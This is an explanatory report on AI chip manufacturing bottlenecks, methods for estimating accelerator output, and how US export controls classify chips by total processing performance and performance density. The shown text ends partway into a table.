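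Packaging is a comparatively cheap step, but in July 2026 it was a tight constraint on production. Wei said that TSMC's lack of packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth, and that he welcomed competition from Intel because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. He said test equipment was in short supply too. TSMC planned to spend 10 to 20% of its 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion, or about $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, masks and other items combined.

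Larger packages add to the pressure on packaging capacity. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*, TSMC already produces packages five times the reticle limit, which is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The company plans to reach nine times the limit and eventually fourteen. A fourteen-reticle package takes up nearly three times the area of a five-reticle one, so the industry could add a lot of packaging capacity and still produce few additional accelerators.

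Packaging is the easiest of the manufacturing steps to duplicate. Intel's competing technology, EMIB-T, connects dies through small silicon bridges. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July that it was meeting its yield and reliability targets and would scale up to meet customers' needs in 2027, but this is untested at high volume. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel and then ran short, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, hinted that it would. If those customers returned, TSMC would have even more of the packaging market than Intel's order book suggests.

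Packaging plants are still an attractive place to count accelerators, because the number becomes definite when logic dies and HBM are combined. Deloitte noted that authorities were already paying more attention in 2025 to where companies package HBM with logic, and expected authorities to ask for the names of packaging firms, as well as locations and destinations. Packaging is spread across more jurisdictions than wafer production. TSMC packages mainly in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and Malaysia, and contract packaging companies in several Asian countries.

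### Design software, masks and materials

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together had about three-quarters of the market for chip-design software in 2024, and probably more for designs at the newest nodes. Developing a substitute would take many years, because the software has to model each foundry's process accurately and foundries have to certify it. The United States has jurisdiction over Synopsys, Cadence and much of Siemens's product, which came from an American firm. It used that power in 2024 and 2025, when it tightened and then eased restrictions on design software, according to Deloitte.

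Restricting access to chip design software is an effective way to deny someone the ability to design chips. Tracking software licences is almost useless for counting chips, however, because the records would look the same whether a design went into ten thousand chips or ten million.

Masks are only slightly better for monitoring production. Each set is specific to one design and one fab, but TSMC makes most of its own masks, so most of its orders don't go through an outside supplier. Its planned Texas fab would include a mask shop, according to *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026). Further up the supply chain, two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all the blank plates for EUV masks.

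How concentrated supply is varies by material. Japanese firms dominate the light-sensitive coatings (photoresists) that fabs use in lithography. Deloitte also lists speciality gases, such as silane, and the minerals gallium, germanium and antimony as possible points of friction. China produces most of the world's gallium and has restricted exports of all three minerals, so it holds the leverage over them. Fabs use more resist and gas as they process more wafers, but they also keep stocks and use the same materials for many products. Purchases could therefore reveal a large undeclared fab, but not a few thousand extra AI wafers in a declared one.

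### How the steps compare

The ranking below is for someone who wants to monitor production. The times given for developing a substitute are rough judgements, except the five years for logic wafers, which is based on Wei's estimate and TSMC's experience in Arizona.

| Rank | Step | Suppliers | Time to build a substitute | Can outsiders count the output? | Main jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
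| 1 | EUV lithography | ASML only | More than 10 years | Yes, as machines sold | Netherlands, with US influence |
| 2 | Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC; Samsung and Intel well behind | About 5 years | Roughly, from revenue by node | Taiwan, with US reach |
| 3 | HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3–5 years | Roughly, from revenue and prices | South Korea, United States |
| 4 | Advanced packaging | TSMC; Intel and OSATs growing | 1–3 years | Roughly, from capacity estimates | Taiwan, United States, other Asian countries |
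| 5 | Masks and key materials | From two to many, depending on the item | 2–10 years | Poorly | Japan; China for some minerals |
| 6 | Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | About 10 years | No | United States |

A government that mainly wanted to stop a rival from making chips would rank design software much higher. The order of HBM and packaging is also debatable. HBM is harder to replace, but an inspector who could enter only one kind of plant would learn more about finished accelerators at a packaging plant.

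### Why custom chips need the same suppliers

Custom accelerators reduce a company's dependence on Nvidia's designs and prices, but they need the same factories as Nvidia's GPUs. TrendForce reported that strong demand for GPUs and XPUs, a trade term that covers custom accelerators, kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines full in the second quarter of 2026. Google's eighth-generation TPUs and Nvidia's Rubin GPUs both use TSMC's 3 nm family, and the TPU 8i and Rubin each carry 288 gigabytes of HBM.

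Technical requirements tend to lead designers of large AI chips to the same three suppliers, even when the chips are for different workloads. Designers want the newest process node they can afford for the logic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data. HBM needs thousands of very short connections to the logic die, which only advanced packaging can provide.

Wei said that TSMC works with customers to divide its wafers among CPUs, GPUs and XPUs, all of which use the same leading-edge processes. While the lines are full, if Google gets more 3 nm wafers next quarter, Nvidia, Apple or another customer will probably get fewer. Axios likewise concluded that custom chips can reduce reliance on Nvidia, but not on the few companies able to manufacture them.

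This concentration helps with monitoring. A government that counted only Nvidia's sales would see a decline if customers switched to TPUs, and might wrongly conclude that the supply of AI computing power had stopped growing. If it counted leading-edge wafers, HBM stacks and packages instead, it would not see that decline. It would still have to find out which wafers were for AI, since phones and ordinary servers use the same nodes.

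Some designs avoid part of this bottleneck. Cerebras, for example, makes each accelerator from a whole wafer and keeps its working data in memory on the silicon itself, so it doesn't need HBM. Counting HBM would miss such chips, but TSMC still makes the wafers, which is another reason to rank logic above memory.

### TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan

TSMC is building enough new capacity to change where advanced chips are made. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei expected the new money to pay for at least four more fabs, counting both wafer and packaging plants, but refused to give a schedule. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reported from TSMC's October call that the company was installing equipment in its second Arizona fab and would begin volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. TSMC is also preparing a 3 nm fab in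 Japan.

Taiwan will keep the largest share of production capacity. Over the next several years TSMC plans 13 new wafer and packaging fabs there and five or six abroad, and it has just added another 3 nm fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. TSMC has also so far done its CoWoS packaging mainly in Taiwan. Until the American packaging plants open, wafers made in Arizona may have to leave the United States to be made into accelerators, which adds a border crossing to the chip's route.

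TSMC might build next in Texas. In November 2026 one of its subsidiaries applied for a property-tax limit on a $22.6 billion project in Brazos County, which would make chips at 2 nm or below. Downing reports that production would not begin until 2031, and that the application includes $14 billion for tools and equipment, mostly budgeted for 2030. The company has not committed to the project. According to CNA's *TSMC unit seeks Texas property tax limit*, the subsidiary calls the tax limit decisive in its filing and names Arizona as a rival site, but an applicant for a tax break has an incentive to say this. The timeline is more informative, because it shows that even the most experienced foundry in the world expects to need about five years.

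### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Custom-chip customers that can't get enough capacity from TSMC, or want a second supplier, are most likely to turn to Samsung or Intel. Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make Tesla's AI6 chip at its new fab in Taylor, Texas, and is reportedly in talks with Anthropic. Counterpoint Research writes that Samsung's main goal is still to improve the yield of its 2 nm process. Until the yield improves, each wafer will contain fewer good dies and customers will have less reason to switch.

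Intel has so far attracted more interest for packaging than for wafers. Google has reportedly reserved Intel packaging for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, which suits a customer that wants to keep making its logic chips at TSMC. Tesla has become the first large wafer customer for Intel's upcoming 14A process, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026).

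Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, is trying to build leading-edge chip production from scratch. It licensed 2 nm technology from IBM, made its first prototype transistors in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims for volume production in fiscal 2027. If it meets that target, it will have taken about five years from its founding, again close to Wei's figure. Large AI companies have not yet given it orders on the scale that TSMC receives.

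None of this had reduced TSMC's share by mid-2026. TrendForce put it at 72% in the first quarter and half a point higher in the second, while Samsung's share fell because its competitors grew faster. The talks and reservations may reduce TSMC's share later in the decade, since most chips ordered now will appear in 2028 or later.

### Terafab

The most ambitious newcomer is Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are building in Grimes County, Texas. They want chips for Tesla's robots and self-driving taxis and for data centres SpaceX hopes to put in space. Musk first tried to buy existing capacity from Intel, TSMC and Micron, but all three refused, according to the Korean outlet The Elec, as cited in *Intel, TSMC и Micron отказали Маску в покупке заводов для производства ИИ-чипов* (2026).

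Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that construction of Terafab's $16.8 billion first phase began in October 2026. The total in planning documents is $55 billion at first and up to $119 billion with later expansions. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* adds that there could be four phases and that the often-quoted floor area of about 9.3 million square metres is for the finished complex, not the part under construction. The companies expect a first test chip from a research site in Austin around May or June 2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028, according to *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026).

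That schedule deserves scepticism because it allows less than two years from the start of construction to volume production, whereas TSMC took about three and a half for its first Arizona fab. Using Intel's 14A process would spare Terafab from developing its own, but Intel has not yet proved 14A in volume production.

The planned output is also hard to reconcile with the budget. Industry observers cited by The Elec think Terafab could produce 100,000 wafers a month before 2030 and later a million. Even the starting figure would be very large for leading-edge wafers, though the article that relays it calls it small by industry standards. TSMC expects to make 120,000 wafers a month at 2 nm by the end of 2026, and a million would be more than eight times that. Terafab's $119 billion budget equals about two years of TSMC's investment at its 2026 rate of $60–64 billion, which seems far too little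 for a plant that size.

TSMC's possible role in Terafab remains undecided. In early October, Musk confirmed talks about a joint venture in which Terafab would offer TSMC money, a stake and guaranteed purchases, according to HardverFokusz.hu. He then said that his own companies would build and run the plant, though TSMC might lease part of it. On 15 October, Wei confirmed the talks but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* suggests a compromise in which Terafab owns the buildings and TSMC independently runs production lines in a leased section. It adds that this would be extremely complicated if Intel's process ran in the same complex, presumably because each company guards its methods from the other. Reports from November mention no agreement.

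### More sites, few operators

New fabs make inspection more expensive because inspectors who want to visit every leading-edge plant have to deal with more governments, more buildings and more shipments between them. A dispute with one of those governments could cut off access to the plants in its territory. A batch of wafers could also go missing more easily when fabrication and packaging take place on different continents.

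The difficulty of monitoring production through company records depends mainly on how many companies operate the fabs. TSMC has to know what each of its fabs is producing, since it promises customers delivery dates and moves work between lines. Its systems record an order for a Google chip whether the wafers start in Tainan or Phoenix. A fab in Arizona or Texas also comes directly under United States law, so the US government would not need the foreign direct product rule to demand its records. TSMC's expansion therefore probably makes monitoring easier on balance for the American authorities, though Taiwan would lose some of its influence over the same chips.

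New operators are a bigger complication, because each has its own records and its own reasons to withhold them. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus are all based in the United States or in countries that cooperate with it on export controls, and three or four companies are still few enough to manage. Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer states wait to reach an agreement. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they are loosening slowly in packaging and hardly at all in logic wafers.

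If Musk's companies ran Terafab as they intend, it would combine logic, memory, packaging and testing on one site and supply its own owners. Elsewhere, separate firms issue the foundry invoices, memory delivery notes and packaging lot records, so a monitor can compare them. At Terafab, one group would keep all these records, and the chips might never be sold. The best outside evidence would come from equipment suppliers. Terafab has reportedly begun ordering from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, which would know roughly how much it could produce but not what it actually made.

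## Estimating how many accelerators can be made

Foundries measure capacity in wafers, so to estimate how many accelerators a fab could supply, an analyst has to work out how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of them will work, and whether there is enough HBM and packaging to finish them. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the error comes from the inputs.

In this invented example, a customer has designed an accelerator with two logic dies of 800 mm² each, close to the reticle limit, and eight HBM stacks. A foundry allocates the customer 10,000 wafers, each 300 mm across.

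### From wafers to working dies

For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation for the number of whole dies, called gross dies, is:

N = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, which gives 88 in the example. AgentCalc's *Semiconductor Wafer Yield Calculator* explains that this is too optimistic because rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle. The second term removes about 24 dies that would hang over the edge. The result is 64.8, or 64 whole dies.

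Other formulas give slightly different answers. Hansch and Biba, in *Advanced MOSFETs and Novel Devices*, subtract one die width from the wafer's radius before calculating the area, which gives 58 dies. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several versions with exact counts and worked out coefficients that make them accurate enough for dies of different sizes and shapes. Fabs also lose space to test sites, an unusable rim and the cutting lines between dies, all of which TechInsights' die calculator includes. A 3 mm rim alone would reduce the estimate of 64.8 to about 62. AnySilicon recommends asking the foundry for the final number, which a monitor with legal authority could do. For anyone else, the error at this step is only about 10%.

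Yield, the share of dies that work, is much less certain. The simplest model is:

Y = exp(−A·D)

D is the number of defects per unit area, so A·D is the average number of defects on a die. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, Y is the share of dies with no defects. At 0.1 defects per cm², an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die has 0.8 defects on average, and 45% of dies work, or about 29 per wafer. Doubling the defect density to 0.2 per cm² cuts output by more than half, to about 13 working dies per wafer, a yield of 20%.

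In practice defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of defects than the simple model predicts. A teaching note from Chulalongkorn University instead uses the formula 1/(1 + AD/2)², which gives about 33 good dies at the lower defect rate and 20 at the higher one. At the lower rate this is close to the simple model's count, but at the higher rate it is about 50% more.

### Finding the scarcest input

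The number of accelerators is the smallest of three figures:

- good logic dies divided by the number of dies in each accelerator
- HBM stacks divided by the number of stacks in each accelerator
- packaging slots, meaning the number of accelerators the packaging lines can assemble

At the lower defect rate, 10,000 wafers contain about 288,000 good dies, enough for 144,000 accelerators. These accelerators would need 1.15 million HBM stacks. If the customer can get only 400,000 stacks, it can finish 50,000 accelerators.

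Packaging needs its own estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the research institute estimates the chip industry's use of components, sizes a package's connecting layer partly by adding up the areas of the logic dies and the memory stacks (11 by 11 mm per stack). In the example, the layer is at least 2,568 mm². For that area, the gross-die formula gives 14 packages per packaging wafer, or somewhat fewer once gaps between the parts are included. If the customer has 8,000 packaging wafers, it can package about 112,000 accelerators.

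Memory therefore limits production to 50,000 accelerators. Twice as much memory would allow 100,000, but three times as much would allow only 112,000, because packaging would then become the limit. Some packages also fail, which wastes the dies and memory inside them. Epoch AI puts the yield of TSMC's more mature CoWoS packaging at 95–99%, so as few as 47,500 of the 50,000 might work.

The memory shortage would also leave the customer with about 188,000 good dies it couldn't use. A monitor should keep counting them, because a later delivery of HBM could turn them into accelerators without any new wafers.

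### How much each assumption matters

The table shows what happens to the example when one or two assumptions change. The third column ignores shortages of memory and packaging.

| Case | Good or usable dies | Accelerators the logic would allow | HBM stacks they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 defects per cm² | 288,000 | 144,000 | 1.15 million |
| 0.2 defects per cm² | 129,000 | 65,000 | 0.52 million |
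| 0.1 defects, half the faulty dies salvaged | 464,000 | 232,000 | 1.86 million |
| 0.2 defects, half the faulty dies salvaged | 385,000 | 192,000 | 1.54 million |
| 0.1 defects, four 400 mm² dies per accelerator | 959,000 | 240,000 | 1.92 million |
| 0.1 defects, half the wafers used for phone chips | 144,000 | 72,000 | 0.58 million |

The supply of logic dies would allow between 65,000 and 240,000 accelerators, but the 400,000 available HBM stacks limit output to 50,000 in every case. In this example, the defect rate would have to rise above about 0.23 per cm² before it reduced output. An analyst should therefore identify the scarce input first and focus on it.

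Salvage makes a big difference when logic is scarce. Designers build spare circuits into large dies and switch off the ones that don't work. Nvidia's H100 uses at most 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die. The assumption that half of faulty dies can be saved is arbitrary, and probably generous at the higher defect rate, since dies with several defects are harder to rescue. It raises the effective yield from 45% to 72% in one case and from 20% to 60% in the other. Only the salvaged yields fall within the 50–85% that Epoch AI considers typical of advanced nodes. An analyst who applied the simple formula to a design with many spare circuits could easily underestimate output by a third or more. Salvaged dies may also be slower, so a count of chips can overstate the computing power they provide.

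Smaller dies help because a defect ruins less silicon and less of the wafer's edge goes to waste. Splitting the same logic area into four dies of 400 mm² raises the possible output by two-thirds. The real gain would be smaller, since the dies need extra circuits to communicate, and a package with more parts has more ways to fail.

The split of wafers between AI and phone chips may be the hardest assumption to check from outside, because both are made on the same lines. Smartphones and PCs drove most of the early demand for TSMC's 3 nm process, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. AI-related wafers now make up just under 60% of 3 nm output, and The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a projection of 86% for 2027. If that projection holds, applying this year's share to next year's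 wafers would underestimate AI output by about 30%, even with a perfect wafer count.

The number of accelerators that can be made from a given supply of wafers also depends on their design. The Decoder reports that, by SemiAnalysis's calculations, moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones to AI would produce about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Wafer records that don't identify the design can therefore leave the number of chips uncertain by a factor of two.

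### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI has published the most detailed public estimate of accelerator output, which mostly works in the opposite direction, from chip sales to manufacturing inputs. The *Methodology* for its separate dataset on chip sales divides companies' revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips, and checks the result against company statements where possible. Epoch AI then calculates how many wafers, packages and memory stacks those chips must have used.

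Google's TPUs show how this works for a custom chip. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. It said custom accelerators made up about 65% of such revenue, which gives $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. The price per chip is not public, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding a profit margin for Broadcom to the estimated manufacturing cost. This gives about $4,100 for the sixth-generation v6e and $12,000 for the seventh-generation v7. At those prices, $12 billion would have paid for 2.9 million chips if Google had bought only the v6e, but only 1 million if it had bought only the v7. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the mix of the two, which Epoch AI bases largely on conversations with experts and analysts.

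To add up different chips, the institute converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed on eight-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. The designers it covers sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. About 560,000 of these came from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese designers whose output is harder to establish, and roughly 9.5 million came from designers outside China. The number of physical chips is different, because Nvidia's newer B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one.

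As a rough test, the next table applies this section's method to the same institute's supply figures. It estimates how many accelerators like the one in the example could have been made from the world's 2025 supplies, assuming 0.1 defects per cm² and 288 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, as in the B300.

| Input | Epoch AI's estimate of 2025 supply | Accelerators it would allow |
|---|---|---|
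| 3 nm and 5 nm logic wafers | 3.8 million | 55 million |
| HBM | $35 billion, or 2.3 billion gigabytes at $15 each | 8 million |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | About 640,000 | 9 million |

Accelerator output can't be estimated from logic wafers alone, because most of them went into other products. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, but more than 90% of HBM and CoWoS packaging. In a later version of the analysis, Epoch AI assumed a shorter delay between making a die and selling the chip, and put the logic share at about 10% and the packaging share at 87%.

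The table's estimates for memory and packaging are too close to show which one limited production over the whole year. HBM usually costs $10 to $20 a gigabyte, and that range alone moves the memory estimate from 12 million accelerators at the low price to 6 million at the high price. The limit also changed during the year. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 84% in the fourth, when they used 97% of the world's HBM. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years as Nvidia's Rubin and other AI chips move to 3 nm (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

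If each of the 8 million accelerators performed like a B300, they would amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents, twice what Epoch AI estimates designers outside China sold. Part of the gap exists because the designers also made older chips, which provide less computing power per gigabyte of memory or per package. Nvidia also ended the year with a reported 700,000 unsold H200s, and some memory went to other buyers or into stock. The calculation therefore gives a reasonable ceiling, not an estimate of sales.

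### Narrowing the range with other evidence

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals where it can, and most span about a factor of two. To produce such intervals, Epoch draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, repeats the calculation many times and looks at the spread of results. In the analysis that produced the 12% figure, it drew each input independently, which would make the interval too narrow if several inputs were wrong for the same reason, such as one analyst's mistaken report.

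Company disclosures are the best test of these estimates. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's revenue model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. Epoch AI did much worse with Amazon's chips, for which it had no comparable revenue figures. It first estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and wrote in its database that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon put the number at 1.4 million.

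The mistaken Trainium2 estimate relied partly on satellite images and Amazon's statements about two large data-centre sites, which suggested that about 1 million chips were running there. That figure was a sound minimum, and the error came from guessing how many more chips Amazon had elsewhere. Evidence from a few sites can therefore rule out low totals for custom chips much better than high ones.

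If an estimate of chip output requires more HBM than SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sold, the estimate is probably too high. This check is useful because the sales figures come from different companies and because memory is a large part of the cost. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025. Converting memory sales into a number of chips requires knowing the mix of products, since an H200 carries 76% more memory than an H100, as Epoch AI points out. Customers also stockpile memory. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the four designers' chips accounted for only 64% of the HBM market by value, and reports suggest that Chinese companies were buying ahead of American export restrictions. An analyst who assumed that all of that quarter's memory went straight into accelerators would have greatly overestimated how many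 had been made.

Electricity provides a third check on the chip count, as long as the power figures aren't derived from that count. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts. But Epoch AI calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum rated draw, so its total can't confirm how many chips there are. Power figures from a utility's records or a data centre's grid connection could help confirm the count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a calculation of this kind, which estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its reported power capacity.

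In the invented example, suppose each accelerator draws 1,400 watts, like a B300, and the data centre needs about twice as much power as the chips alone. Running 144,000 accelerators would take about 400 megawatts, and running 50,000 would take about 140. A customer with a single 150-megawatt site could not be running all 144,000, though it could be storing the rest in a warehouse.

Timing can make good evidence appear to conflict. Epoch AI assumes that a logic die leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Installation adds a further delay. In a market that is growing quickly, a quarter's wafer output should therefore exceed what the same quarter's sales imply, and power use should lag behind both. Agreement between analysts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they often draw on the same supply-chain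 reports. Epoch AI estimates that Google used 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, very close to another firm's estimate of 80,000. JP Morgan's estimate was 96,000, but it covered all of Broadcom and may include chips for Meta.

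## Deciding whether a chip design falls under control

Whether a chip needs an export licence depends first on its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code under which the United States lists controlled goods. Advanced computing chips come under ECCN 3A090. The entry lists tensor processing units and application-specific integrated circuits alongside GPUs, so a custom accelerator is subject to the same tests as a merchant GPU.

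The thresholds below come from the full entry that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in February 2025. Neither Holland & Knight nor National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports any change to them in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Total processing performance

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

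MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and neural network computation consists mostly of these operations. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. A datasheet figure in trillions of operations per second usually includes this doubling already, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length of the longer input to the multiplication.

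Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score at either precision. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If the scores differ, the highest counts. The exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip and ignores the higher advertised speeds that come from sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications by zero.

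Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100 with sparsity and half that, 1,979 trillion, without it. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, which matches the figure in National Law Review (2026). National Law Review also lists 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for the B300. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 8-bit operations, but its TPP is higher because it is calculated from 4-bit operations, at which the B300 is about 50% faster.

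### Performance density and the thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface and which foundries have used since the 16 nm and 14 nm generation. Memory dies and logic dies made on older processes do not count, so adding cheap silicon from an old fab does not lower the density.

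| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Neither paragraph of 3A090 covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if it is not "designed or marketed" for data centres. The same silicon could therefore be controlled in a server but not in a car. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is covered whatever its purpose, so the entry includes Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285.

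A chip's purpose still matters for licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying for a licence. The February 2025 entry allows two, NAC and ACA, for 3A090.b chips meant for data centres and for 3A090.a chips of 4,800 or more not meant for data centres. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) described a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters could ship only after notifying BIS. The entry also lists the exceptions AIA and LPP, which BIS abolished in November 2026.

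A company may never market its custom accelerator, but the control still covers the chip if it was "designed" for data centres. That purpose is seldom in doubt, since few companies would build a chip with fast links to thousands of other chips for any other use.

### Two custom accelerators

Google's Ironwood is easy to classify. Its peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives a TPP of 36,912, more than seven times the 4,800 threshold, so it falls under 3A090.a.1 regardless of die area.

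Meta's older MTIA 200 is a closer case. Meta gives a peak of 708 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity and 354 trillion without. The TPP should be calculated from the figure without sparsity, which gives 2,832 rather than 5,664. Meta lists the die area as 421 mm², so the performance density is 6.7. The chip therefore falls under 3A090.a.2, but only because of its density.

If Meta had kept the die area secret, an outsider could have calculated the chip's TPP but not determined which paragraph of the entry applied. Under the entry, a chip's performance is assumed to be the highest value its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, but a custom chip may have no public manual.

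### Why BIS added density

The first version of the entry, from October 2022, covered chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best GPUs with slower connections, which it could sell in China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with the present paragraphs .a and .b. Mondaq noted that performance density replaced connection speed.

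A test of total performance alone would have been easy to avoid. For example, a hypothetical chip that performs 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 400 mm² of silicon has a TPP of 300 × 8 = 2,400, half the 4,800 threshold. A buyer could put two on a board and reach 4,800, with some loss of speed when they exchange data. But splitting a design this way does not change its performance density, because each half has half the performance and half the area. The hypothetical chip has a density of 2,400 ÷ 400 = 6.0, just above 5.92, so it falls under 3A090.a.2 if its designer intends it for data centres.

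The designer could lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon. A die of 410 mm² would have a density of 5.85, which moves the chip from paragraph .a to .b. To escape .b as well, the chip would need more than 1,500 mm² at a TPP of 2,400, far more than a lithography machine can print as one die. If the designer also cut the TPP to just under 2,400, about 750 mm² would be enough, but that is still almost twice the original area for slightly less performance.

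Nvidia accepted that kind of cost with the H20, which it made for China. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just below both sets of limits in paragraph .b. It also has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. TPP and performance density don't measure memory, so they understated the H20's usefulness for inference. Although the H20 was below the limits, the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the chip to China.

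| Chip | Peak rate without sparsity, in trillions a second | TPP | Logic area | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 | Not needed | Not needed | .a.1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | .a.1 |
| Meta MTIA 200 | 354 at 8 bits | 2,832 | 421 mm² | 6.7 | .a.2 |
| Invented chip | 300 at 8 bits | 2,400 | 400 mm² | 6.0 | .a.2 |
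| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Neither |

The density criterion makes splitting performance across several chips less attractive but does not prevent it. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside both paragraphs however dense it is, and ten chips with a TPP of 1,590 each would together slightly exceed one H100. Connecting ten chips loses more speed and uses more power than connecting two, so a buyer would get noticeably less from them than their combined TPP suggests.

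### What a foundry can verify

These tests work well for anyone with an accurate datasheet. A foundry may have only the layout and the customer's description of the chip. Analysing the layout would not be enough to determine whether the design is controlled, even if the contract allowed it.

Suppose the invented chip contains 100,000 multiply-accumulate units, each completing one operation per clock cycle. At 1.5 GHz they perform 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, which gives the TPP of 2,400. At 1 GHz the TPP falls to 1,600 and the density to 4.0, so the same chip falls under paragraph .b. At 0.9 GHz it falls outside both paragraphs. The entry requires the highest speed theoretically possible, but a layout doesn't include the clock speed. An engineer would have to find the arithmetic units among billions of transistors and then work out how fast they could run. A dishonest customer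 could declare 0.9 GHz to the foundry and run the chips at 1.5 GHz.

BIS first tried to help foundries by defining a warning sign, or "red flag". Under the October 2023 rule, a foundry had reason to suspect that it needed a licence if the product would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer said about the product's performance. The foundry then had to ask about the use, the user and the destination. If the answers left it unsure whether it needed a licence, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for one.

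In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the red flag's cutoff of 50 billion transistors was too high, because chips with fewer transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds. Foundries could not use the red flag to check what customers said about those chips. It also required high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it did not cover large accelerators that used other kinds of memory.

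BIS therefore turned to facts that manufacturers can check for themselves. A foundry knows immediately which process node it is using, and it can establish the number of transistors in the finished product together with the packaging company. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. It can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from a designer BIS accepts, or, for some designers, with a low enough transistor count. The count has to come from the foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and Country Group D:5, or from a packaging company on BIS's approved list. It has to be below these limits:

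| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
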